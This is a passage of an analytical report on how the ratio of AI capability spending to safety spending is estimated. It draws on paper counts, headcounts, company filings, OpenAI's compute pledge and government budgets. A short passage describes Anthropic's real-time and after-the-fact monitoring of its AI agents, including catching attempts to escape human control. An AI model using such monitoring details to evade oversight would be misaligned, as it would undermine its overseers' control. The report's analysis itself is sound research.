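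He repeated the comparison before a summit in India in February 2026. Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, a repost of a news story, adds that the field had seen a "thousandfold increase" in a decade, from billions to trillions. This multiple is about as big as the capability-to-safety ratios people quote, but it compares AI investment with its level a decade earlier.

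Russell's best-documented comparisons are therefore with the Manhattan Project and with the $15 quadrillion, which also appears in StationLM (2025), a summary of the December interview. If he often used 2,000 to 1 as well, it is a little surprising that the figure is so hard to find. He may have used it in an unpublished lecture or told Harris in person. He may also have been repeating someone else's number.

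The documentary *The AI Doc*, which reached cinemas on 27 March 2026, is another possible route. Tristan Harris appears in it and helped get it made. But the statistic Sam Harris remembered from the film was the headcount of 20,000 against 200, and Tristan Harris agreed with that number and credited the spending ratio to Russell.

### Reconstructing the sum

Everything from here on is reconstruction, and there is no evidence that Russell or Harris did any of these sums. A ratio of 2,000 to 1 fixes only the relation between safety spending, N, and capability spending, D:

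N = D / 2,000

Any estimate of safety spending gives a ratio of two thousand to one when paired with a capability figure two thousand times as large, so the ratio's credibility depends on whether that capability figure is believable for the same year.

Four denominators are worth trying. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* estimates that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024, and working backwards from that gives the first. The second is the $410 billion for 2025. The third is the capital spending that four companies planned for 2026, up to $740 billion in total. Fortune reported that October, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The fourth is Russell's own figure of a trillion.

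| Capability spending | What it would count | Year | Implied safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Unknown; the amount needed to match the 2024 safety estimate | 2024 | $100 million |
| $410 billion | Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2025 | $205 million |
| $740 billion | The same four companies' plans, at the upper end | 2026 | $370 million |
| $1 trillion | Russell's figure for general AI budgets | 2026 | $500 million |

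The $200 billion version is the most plausible, mainly because only it fits what Harris said about the figure's age. The amount is also believable for data-centre spending in 2024, since it is about half of what the four companies spent on capital projects a year later. If this version is right, the ratio divides private capital spending by a safety total made up largely of philanthropic grants.

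The 2023 data give a similar answer. For the ratio to be two thousand to one, capability spending would have to be $160 billion against McAleese's $80 million from three large funds, or $250 billion against the wider total of about $125 million.

The 2025 version fits the word "currently" on *Modern Wisdom*. For the ratio to be 2,000 to 1, safety spending would have to be $205 million, $72 million more than the $133 million Harris gave for research organisations. Company teams and academics could plausibly account for the difference, since McAleese put their combined safety spending at about $43 million in 2023 and it has probably grown. With the $133 million alone, the ratio would be about 3,100 to 1. But nobody in 2024 could have calculated a ratio from what companies spent in 2025. For 2,000 to 1 to be right in both years, safety and capability spending would both have to have doubled,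 which is possible but would be a coincidence.

The 2026 versions are even less likely to be the origin of the figure. Russell's trillion dollars was a forecast, and he gave it in December 2025, more than a year and a half after the ratio supposedly existed. Safety spending of $370 million or $500 million in 2026 is conceivable, but it is roughly three to four times Harris's figure for research organisations, so companies' own safety work would probably have to make up most of it. The ratio would then no longer compare donors' money with companies' money, as the 2024 version mostly does.

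Rounding makes these estimates less precise. If "2,000" could mean anything from 1,500 to 2,500, the $410 billion implies safety spending of between $164 million and $273 million.

Harris described the larger side of the ratio as money for making AI "more powerful". Taken strictly, that leaves out data centres that serve customers, which makes $200 billion harder to reach. Hilton's middle estimate for spending on capabilities in 2020 was roughly $13 billion, which would have had to grow about fifteenfold in four years to reach $200 billion. That could have happened, given how fast the industry was growing, but capital spending reaches $200 billion much more easily. If someone counted capital spending, the ratio for research and training alone was lower than 2,000 to 1.

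## Which figures count papers or people instead of money?

"Two percent of research", the "1 to 3%" in a prominent *Science* paper, and the ratios of 30 to 1, 99 to 1 and 300 to 1 are all based on counts of papers or people. Some of these figures come with a published method, unlike "two thousand to one", because papers are public while companies don't publish most of their budgets. But a count of papers or staff gives a spending ratio only if each paper or researcher costs the same in safety and capability work. Capability work costs far more for each, mainly because it uses so much more computing.

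### The 2% of papers

In April 2024, Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory announced its estimate that about 30,000 articles on AI safety came out between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research (*The state of global AI safety research*). Those figures imply a total of about 1.5 million AI articles. The number of safety articles per year grew by 315% over the period.

Nobody can read that many, so ETO trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles automatically. According to ETO's notes on the definition, staff at its parent organisation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), first labelled a sample of articles as safety research or not. ETO then wrote simple rules to predict these labels from keywords and other clues, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. It used them to roughly label a larger set of articles, trained the classifier on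 those labels, tested it, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

The program used the year of publication as one clue to whether an article was about safety. The study also measures growth, and a program that rates recent articles as more likely to be about safety will produce a higher growth figure. It is unclear how much difference this made.

False positives matter a lot because the safety category is so small. If the classifier wrongly picked out just 1% of the roughly 1.47 million other articles, it would add nearly 15,000 to the safety total, or half of what ETO found. Missed safety articles would make the total too low.

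ETO's definition covers research on making sure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. It includes work on robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human intentions, monitoring, testing, and user training. A paper on a credit-scoring system that discriminates by race counts as much as one on a system that resists being switched off. ETO normally leaves out research agendas, most work on privacy, and theoretical arguments about what fairness is, and policy research is less likely to qualify under its definition.

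ETO therefore counts a much wider range of technical work than the donors do, but it omits some of the governance work they fund. Because the grants and the papers cover different sets of work, dividing the grant totals by ETO's count would not give the cost of a safety paper.

ETO is part of CSET, which received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Semafor. ETO's researchers chose a broad definition of safety, which makes safety's share larger. That counts against any suspicion that they wanted safety to look neglected because their funder is the largest donor in the field.

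The 2% is also an average over countries and years. Semafor reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were on safety, compared with 1% for China. A politician who quotes 2% as the share of American research therefore understates it by more than half. The Chinese figure is less certain because ETO's data omit articles that appeared only in Chinese.

ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research as a whole more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. Safety research quadrupled over the same years, so its share must have risen, and may have nearly doubled.

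A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* moved the window to 2018–2023 and counted about 45,000 safety articles, up 312% over the period and still about 2% of the total. ETO acknowledged that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and called its numbers estimates.

The latest data, on ETO's *AI safety* page, cover 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. In the previous edition, American authors had 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The American count fell when 2024 replaced 2018, even though the same page shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO therefore probably changed its data or the way it assigns articles to countries, and it would be a mistake to join the editions into one trend.

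### Where "1 to 3%" came from

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that "Only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety". The final version in *Science* cites a 2022 CSET brief and ETO's web page on AI safety research, accessed on 12 February 2024, for this estimate.

The brief is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022). Acharya also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Toner and Acharya used a map of scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by which papers cite each other. They found 42 clusters that were made up mostly of AI papers and in which at least 5% of papers contained safety keywords, such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning". They then read the titles, followed by the abstracts, and kept eight clusters.

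The eight clusters cover three technical topics: robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from human behaviour or feedback. They contain 15,197 papers, or 0.8% of the over 1.9 million papers in all clusters where most papers were on AI. Toner and Acharya reported this share as "less than 1 percent".

Toner and Acharya used a random sample to estimate what share of each of the eight clusters was about safety. Applying their estimates leaves about 12,500 papers, or roughly 0.65% of the total. They warned that the clusters they excluded probably contained many relevant papers, so the true share could be higher. The largest of the eight, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A donor worried about losing control of AI would probably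 not count most of those papers.

The bottom of the 1–3% range therefore comes from a figure slightly under 1%. The top is harder to explain, since neither ETO's announcement nor the CSET brief gives 3%. ETO's page may have shown a different number in February 2024, seven weeks before the announcement, or the co-authors may have allowed a percentage point either side of 2%.

Newer data from the leading conferences give a higher share, even though they use a narrower definition of safety that leaves out fairness and reliability. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post, covers all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classified it as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share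 rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

These conferences are a small and selective part of AI research, which probably explains most of the difference from ETO's 2%. According to the post, the count also misses preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety work appears. The 8.3% figure therefore fairly describes what the main machine learning conferences accepted in early 2026, but it is a poor guide to AI research or AI safety as a whole.

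According to the post, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Farquhar and McAleese counted safety spending mainly by adding up the budgets and grants of such organisations, so their method now misses the funding for most of the conference papers.

### Why 2% of papers isn't 2% of money

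Papers vary enormously in cost. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 is a single publication, but Bengio and colleagues mention in a note that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of the whole process of developing GPT-4 at over $100 million.

Let N be the number of papers, k the average cost of a paper, and U the spending that never leads to a paper, with the subscript c for capability and s for safety. The spending ratio is

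R = (N_c × k_c + U_c) / (N_s × k_s + U_s).

The ratio of capability spending to safety spending equals the ratio of papers only if the average cost per paper is the same on both sides and neither side has spending that produces no counted papers, or if the differences happen to cancel.

Every number in this example is invented. Researchers publish 10,000 AI papers in a year, 200 of them on safety. Each safety paper costs $100,000, and so does each of 9,300 others. The remaining 500 come from large labs and cost $10 million each, mostly for computing. The labs spend another $14 billion on capability work that they don't publish.

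| What the ratio includes | Safety | Capability | Ratio | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers only | 200 papers | 9,800 papers | 49 to 1 | 2% |
| Cost of the papers | $20 million | $5.93 billion | About 300 to 1 | 0.3% |
| Cost of the papers and unpublished capability work | $20 million | $19.93 billion | About 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| The same, with $480 million of unpublished safety work | $500 million | $19.93 billion | About 40 to 1 | 2.4% |

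In this example, 2% of papers corresponds to 0.1% of the money if all the safety work is published. If the labs also spend $480 million on unpublished safety testing and monitoring, the share of money rises above 2%. So the share of money can be higher or lower than the share of papers.

Some writers cite ETO's count of papers and then draw conclusions about money, though an outright claim that safety gets 2% of AI spending, with ETO as the source, is hard to find. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported the share of papers correctly in its headline and main text, though its summary turned 2% into "less than 2%". It then said the study showed that universities, governments, companies and funders need to "invest more effort and money in AI safety", but ETO hadn't measured money. A shortage of safety papers could come from a lack of funding, a lack of interested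 researchers, or companies not publishing their safety work. DailyAI itself mentioned that large companies have extensive unpublished safety research.

In a more influential paper, Bengio and colleagues similarly wrote, just before giving the 1–3% figure, that humanity is "pouring vast resources" into making AI more powerful and far less into safety. That figure is the only number they offer in support. They accurately call it a share of publications, but a reader who skims will remember it as a share of resources. They also ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which invites readers to compare 1–3% of papers with 33% of money.

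### Counts of people

Headcounts reflect spending more closely than papers do, because salaries are part of spending, but the best-known headcounts were made less carefully than the paper counts.

| Who | Year | Safety side | Other side | Ratio | Where the numbers came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin | 2023 | People who work on safety | People who build AI and make it more capable | 30 to 1 | No source in the talk |
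| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2023 | 300 | 100,000 | 333 to 1, rounded to 300 | An online post, and a guess from conference attendance |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI only | 2023 | About 7 | The rest of about 400 staff | About 56 to 1 | Approximate size of one team |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | 1 | 99 | 99 to 1 | A figure of speech |
| Sam Harris | 2026 | 200 | 20,000 | 100 to 1 | His memory of a documentary |

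Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave the 30-to-1 figure in a talk on 9 March 2023 (the date on the center's *The AI Dilemma* page). In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris describes a "30 to one gap" between people who build AI or do "gain of function research" on it (a virology term for experiments that give a virus new abilities) and people who work on safety. At the AI for Good event, he applied the same ratio to people publishing on each subject.

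A ratio of 30 to 1 is a safety share of 3.2%, which would fit the range in the *Science* paper if the figure began as a count of publications. Harris and the *Science* co-authors might have relied on the same older estimate, though nothing confirms this.

Aschenbrenner (2023) gave a ratio ten times larger in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, published on 29 March, less than three weeks after the talk. Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, took the figure of 300 full-time technical safety researchers from "a recent post". This was probably McAleese's 2022 count, which has the same number and adds 100 people in non-technical work.

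The 100,000 figure is much shakier. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites 30,000 attendees at one machine learning conference, ICML, in 2021, and calls it "plausible" that at least 100,000 people work on machine learning, without explaining how it gets from the first number to the second. If the total were 30,000, the ratio would be about 100 to 1. Counting all these people as capability researchers is also too broad, since the total would include someone who uses machine learning to read X-rays. Harris's 30 to 1 and Aschenbrenner's 300 to 1 can both be true if Harris and Aschenbrenner define the two groups differently. With 100,000 people working on capabilities, 30 to 1 would mean about 3,300 working on safety.

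Aschenbrenner's OpenAI comparison has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It compares one alignment team with the whole company, including people who do no research, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges.

Hinton's remark compares numbers of people, but it isn't a count. Speaking at the Collision conference in Toronto in 2023, he contrasted "99 very smart people" trying to make AI better with one trying to stop it from taking over, and added that "maybe you want it more balanced" (full remark in Boran, *Godfather of AI*). He also wanted governments to encourage big companies to put "comparable resources" into understanding how AI could go wrong, so he moved from people to resources within one conversation. In University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he mentioned only people, telling young researchers to compare how many work on improving AI with how many work on keeping it under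 control. His 99 to 1 is a safety share of exactly 1%, so it would be easy to mistake for a source of the "one percent" spending claim, but Wiblin had published "over 100 times" six years earlier.

The best recent headcount covers AI safety but not capabilities. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese listed organisations, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and publications, and then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of staff. The technical list includes 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

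Readers thought some of these numbers were too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at over 40. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years rose with each revision, as if each count had missed people, and suggested that the 2025 total might be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that the list had grown and that the new model assumed each organisation had always been its current size, which inflates the early years. McAleese also agreed that the count could miss many company staff who work on safety part of the time.

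The technical safety field doubled in three years, which is growth of about 26% a year. A commenter thought the number of capability researchers was growing by 30–40% a year, after comparing this kind of data with figures for them. If so, the ratio of capability to safety researchers has been rising even though the safety field grew.

The count of safety researchers falls to almost zero if it includes only people who work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. In the 2026 post *PSA*, two people who work in AI safety reported that almost nobody in the field does this, including themselves. They later softened the title, because much of the field's other work aims at the same goal indirectly. Aschenbrenner had similarly complained in 2023 that most of the 300 were not working on the core problem. By that standard, only a small fraction of the 1,100 in McAleese's count would qualify.

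Aschenbrenner's 300 safety researchers would cost $90 million a year at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 each, close to the $80 million that McAleese found in grants from three large funds for 2023. His 100,000 capability researchers would cost $30 billion at the same rate. But four companies alone had capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025, or $4.1 million for each of those 100,000 people. Data centres and chips make up most of the difference, so a capability-to-safety ratio that counts people will usually be well below one that includes capital spending.

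### What companies publish

Because the money is concentrated in a few companies, it seems natural to count what they publish. In the 8 January 2026 study of company websites, Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index begins in 2023. Gemini Flash 3, a language model, estimated from the title alone the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share changed over time.

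OpenAI's curve rose, and Finke thought the company looked better than its reputation. DeepMind's rose slightly, although much of its output was about applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's fell clearly, which surprised Finke because people in the field usually rank it first for safety. Finke said the fall might only mean that Anthropic's capability teams had started to publish more, but still concluded that the company's reputation came mostly from 2023.

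The finding about Anthropic is the weakest of the three, because the program missed the company's separate site for alignment research. After a reader of the forum version listed the missing safety posts, Finke agreed to add them in a second version. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to that site over time, that could explain some or all of the decline. The samples are also small, and Finke noted that the companies' margins of error overlap or nearly overlap.

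Other counts put the companies in a different order. At the three conferences, Google DeepMind had authors on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. In McAleese's headcount, Anthropic has the most safety researchers of the three and OpenAI the fewest. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, but includes Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, with 93. Publishing habits seem to explain much of this, since a company that puts its research on its own website will rank low in a count of academic articles however much it spends.

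A second objection from the comments is that none of the three companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable, because competitors could use it, whereas many labs are willing to publish safety work. Finke had expected successful capability results to appear after about six months, but the commenter replied that the leading labs rarely share them at all. Safety's share of published work can therefore be much higher than its share of all research, and a lab could raise the published share by keeping more of its capability research secret. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its main language models, which lowers its safety share.

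## What do companies and governments disclose about their own safety spending?

Publication counts are a poor guide to labs that keep their most valuable work secret, and no leading AI company appears to publish an annual safety budget. The nearest substitutes are one week of computing data from Anthropic and a 2023 pledge that OpenAI, by several accounts, never kept. Governments disclose more. British figures show about 7 times as much money for AI as for AI safety, and Canadian figures show about 50 times as much. Both ratios are far below those people quote for the industry.

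### Company accounts

The most promising document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, as American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. These rules affect who decides how much to spend on safety, but they don't set an amount.

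The filing does disclose computing costs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier. Revenue was $16.286 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so operating costs were about $17 billion, just over half of it for computing. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing financial instruments. Treating the net loss as AI spending would make the denominator almost five times as large as total operating costs.

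None of the costs in that report is a safety cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a blogger who writes mostly about AI and its dangers, lists ten main takeaways. They cover computing commitments, cash and corporate control, but not a safety budget. Mowshowitz would probably have listed a safety budget if he had found one, so its absence is weak evidence that the filing has no separate safety line. American accounting rules wouldn't require one, because a company has to report its total research and development costs but not what the research was for.

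A company selling shares also has a reason to keep its safety costs vague. A large safety budget looks responsible to a regulator, but an investor may see it as money that could have gone into products. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

The filing also contains very large numbers that are easy to misuse. Forlini (2026) uses one in the headline *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably by counting a different set of contracts. Both figures are totals for future years. Doubling the computing expense for the first half of 2026 gives about $18 billion a year, so dividing the $567 billion by one year of safety spending would give a ratio more than thirty times too high for 2026.

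*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by capefearadvisors, gives headline figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 statement, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. These figures don't show safety spending separately, but they allow a rough check on the "two thousand to one" ratio. For that ratio to hold inside OpenAI, safety spending would have to be about $17 million a year.

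Safety spending of $17 million, or a ratio of 2,000 to 1, is possible for OpenAI only if "safety" means a small group of specialists. McAleese's 2025 headcount listed 15 technical safety researchers at the company. At the $300,000 each that Farquhar assumed in 2017, they would cost $4.5 million, and the ratio would be over 7,500 to 1. Their true cost is probably several times higher, because salaries at the big labs and the computing each researcher uses have risen a great deal since then. Under a broad definition that includes testing products before release, $17 million looks far too low for a company of OpenAI's size.

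AI safety spending at Google DeepMind and Meta is even harder to assess because Meta and DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, each report research and development spending for the whole company, which covers advertising systems and headsets as well as AI models. Hilton and McAleese could use DeepMind's own total expenses, but McAleese still had to guess the size of the safety team.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that the company had spent more than $20 billion on safety and security since 2016, including about $5 billion in the previous year, and that around 40,000 people worked on it. The hearing was about protecting children online, and much of this work consists of finding and removing harmful posts and accounts. It has very little to do with controlling advanced AI. But counting the $5 billion as safety spending, and comparing it with the $410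 billion that four companies spent on capital projects in 2025, would give a ratio of about 82 to 1 before any other safety spending was included.

### One week of computing at Anthropic

Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research computing went to safety is the only such figure from a leading lab that can be found. The company published it a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes one of the company's reasons for measuring computing: it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips use electricity, sit in known buildings and can keep records of what they run. An outsider can check those records more easily than a claim about how much of a researcher's week went to safety.

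Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have checked the 6%. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures like this one. It also expects the numbers to change if the labs agree to slow down, since one way to do that is to move computing from capability research to safety.

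EconoTimes reports that in the same week, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of research computing, twice as much as safety. The two shares may overlap, because an AI agent can also do safety research, so adding them could count some computing twice.

What would 6% be worth in dollars? Anthropic's computing bill allows a rough calculation. Let F be the fraction of that bill that goes to research, with the rest going mainly to answering customers. Safety computing in half a year is then

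0.06 × F × $8.945 billion.

| Fraction of computing spent on research (F) | Safety computing in half a year | At an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $537 million | About $1.1 billion |
| Half | $268 million | About $540 million |
| A fifth | $107 million | About $215 million |

Even the figure in the bottom row is about twice the estimate of just over $100 million for global safety spending in 2024. If the calculation is even roughly right, a tally of grants now leaves out most safety spending.

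The exact amounts are not very reliable. Safety's share comes from a week in July, but the bill covers January to June. Large training runs come in bursts, so safety's share could look unusually high in a week without one. Anthropic also chose what counted as safety, and its definition may be wider than the one donors use. The ratio is still 16 to 1 however large the dollar figure for safety is, because the figure for capability research grows along with it.

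### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI had made a much bigger promise in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a team led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control an AI system smarter than all of them combined. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes the commitment as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". People often shorten this to "20% of its computing", which would be a ratio of 4 to 1.

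OpenAI's July 2023 pledge covers a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Compute it secured later doesn't add to the pledge, so if its total grew quickly, the pledged amount would be much less than a fifth of the compute it had over that period.

Let C be the computing that OpenAI could do in a year with what it had secured in July 2023, and suppose that its capacity grows by a factor of g each year. Over four years it can do

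C × (1 + g + g² + g³)

in total. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each. The first reading gives the team 0.8C over the whole period and the second gives it 0.2C. The growth rates below are assumptions, chosen to show the effect.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Safety share of four years' computing, at 20% of C a year | The same, at 5% of C a year |
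|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Doubles | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Triples | 2% | 0.5% |

If capacity tripled every year, the team's share in the fourth year would be 0.7% on the generous reading and 0.2% on the other. OpenAI could have fully kept its promise and still had a ratio of more than 100 to 1 that year. "Secured" is also ambiguous. It might include chips the company had ordered but not yet received, which would make C larger.

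By most accounts OpenAI fell far short of even the smaller promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it got far less than 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 computing capacity. OpenAI reset each team's computing budget every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but according to these sources, senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people with more than three years of the pledge left.

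Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing, on the oldest hardware. That is a ratio of between 49 and 99 to 1. Older chips do less work per hour, so if the share counts chips, and an old chip does a third as much work as a new one, 2% of the chips is about 0.7% of the computing.

The reported 1% to 2% also matches another reading of the pledge that Kahn's source mentioned, in which the team would get 1% or 2% for three years and most of its allocation in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI wasn't yet behind schedule when it closed the team. Nobody seems to have believed in this schedule at the time, but the pledge was worded so loosely that nobody could have proved a breach before 2027.

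Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their jobs or their shares. Leike, however, wrote publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the trouble worsened with the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but another said it had been there from the start. OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's request for comment.

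Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They said safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and they emphasized testing models under development over theories about future ones. OpenAI's safety spending could therefore have fallen under a narrow definition of safety while rising under a broad one. The company has not released the figures that would show whether it did.

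OpenAI's 1% to 2% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic cares three to six times as much about safety. OpenAI's figure is the Superalignment team's share of the company's computing, apparently including computing used to serve customers. Anthropic's is the share of its research computing that went to all safety work. If half of Anthropic's computing went to research, its 6% would be 3% of the total. OpenAI also had safety staff outside the Superalignment team, whose computing its figure leaves out.

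### Hinton's third

Geoffrey Hinton talked about numbers of people in 2023, but by 2025 he was talking about computing. That April he told CBS News that AI companies should devote far more of their computing power to safety, "like a third". CBS then asked the labs mentioned in its report how much they used for safety research, and none gave a number. Two months later, Hinton said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that OpenAI had promised a significant fraction of its computing to safety research and then reduced it. Kahn's sources, however, said the team never received that fraction.

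A third for safety would be a ratio of 2 to 1, but Hinton's remark doesn't specify whether he meant a third of research computing or of all computing. If he meant research computing, Anthropic would have to multiply its July share by about five and a half. If he meant all computing, and half of it serves customers, safety would take two thirds of the research half and capability research would get the remaining third. Under this second reading, growth in customer use could offset an increase in a lab's safety research.

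The labs may have had ordinary commercial reasons for not answering CBS, since a rival could learn a lot from their computing budgets. Anthropic later avoided revealing its budget by disclosing a percentage without a total. That makes the other companies' silence harder to explain on commercial grounds alone, though some may not keep records that would answer the question.

### Costs that serve both safety and sales

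A lab that wanted to publish a safety budget would face what accountants call joint costs, where one expense produces two things. Instruction training and pre-release testing both make a model safer and easier to sell, and any way of splitting their cost is a convention. Security is also a joint cost, because it keeps criminals from stealing a powerful model and protects the company's most valuable trade secret. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike, as Kahn quotes it, listed rigorous testing, "world-class security" and "harmony of safety and capabilities" as parts of OpenAI's approach to safety, which would put a good deal of ordinary engineering in the safety budget.

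An invented example shows how much the ratio depends on what counts as safety spending. A lab spends $10 billion in a year: $100 million on research useful only for safety, $900 million on instruction training, testing and security, and $9 billion on what is plainly capability work.

| Treatment of the $900 million | Safety | Capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capability | $100 million | $9.9 billion | 99 to 1 |
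| Split evenly | $550 million | $9.45 billion | About 17 to 1 |
| All safety | $1 billion | $9 billion | 9 to 1 |

Using the same accounts, a critic could therefore honestly report a capability-to-safety spending ratio of 99 to 1, while the lab's press office could honestly report 9 to 1.

One option is to count only what the company would not have spent if it cared only about profit. This is close to what most campaigners mean by safety spending, since it measures what the company gives up. But nobody can observe what the company would have spent in that case, so the figure rests on a guess. The figure would also fall if customers started to insist on safer models, because the company would then be paying for the same safety for commercial reasons.

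Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents is a good test case for what counts as safety spending. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and that its real-time system had blocked about one in 47,000 of them. A second system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. The monitoring might catch an AI system trying to escape human control, which is safety in the narrowest sense, but it might also catch an agent about to delete a colleague's files, which any company would pay to prevent.

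Researchers who want to limit capability research have had to draw this line. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a rule for deciding how much of a company's computing counts as capability research, but accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact rule. They would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, because a company under a limit would try to relabel its research. They also treat activities that need little computing as negligible.

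Both choices make sense for a limit, but they would bias a safety share downwards. Doubtful cases would go in the denominator, and safety work that depends more on people than on chips would barely be counted. The simplest rule Westover and Sheffield consider, but don't adopt, counts everything an AI company does as capability work, which would make safety's share zero by definition.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce such figures regularly. The company would log every job its chips run, including the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and kind of work. It would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into capability and other work, and publish the totals. In the paper's illustration, which uses made-up percentages, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20%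 with one.

Their sample log lists monitoring separately from research and development. If Anthropic keeps its accounts similarly, the 6% would exclude agent monitoring and understate its total safety effort.

Dean and Larsen think extra checks could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing, a lab that reported a safety share of 6% could have a true share anywhere from zero to 12%. An error of that size hardly matters to a capability figure of 66%, so a system accurate enough to verify a slowdown might still be too imprecise to verify a safety budget.

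### Government budgets

Joint costs are less of a problem for governments, because they tend to fund safety through separate bodies with their own budgets. Canada is the clearest case. In April 2024 its government announced a package of about C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million for a safety institute. The ratio of the remaining C$2.35 billion to the safety funding is 47 to 1, and safety's share of the total is about 2.1%.

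This ratio barely moves under other reasonable definitions. About C$2 billion of the package was for computing, and counting only that as capability spending gives 40 to 1. The rest included money to help businesses adopt AI and to retrain workers, which is hard to call capability spending at all. There was also about C$5 million for an office to enforce a planned AI law. Adding that to the safety side, with everything else on the other, gives about 43 to 1. (The bill lapsed in January 2025.)

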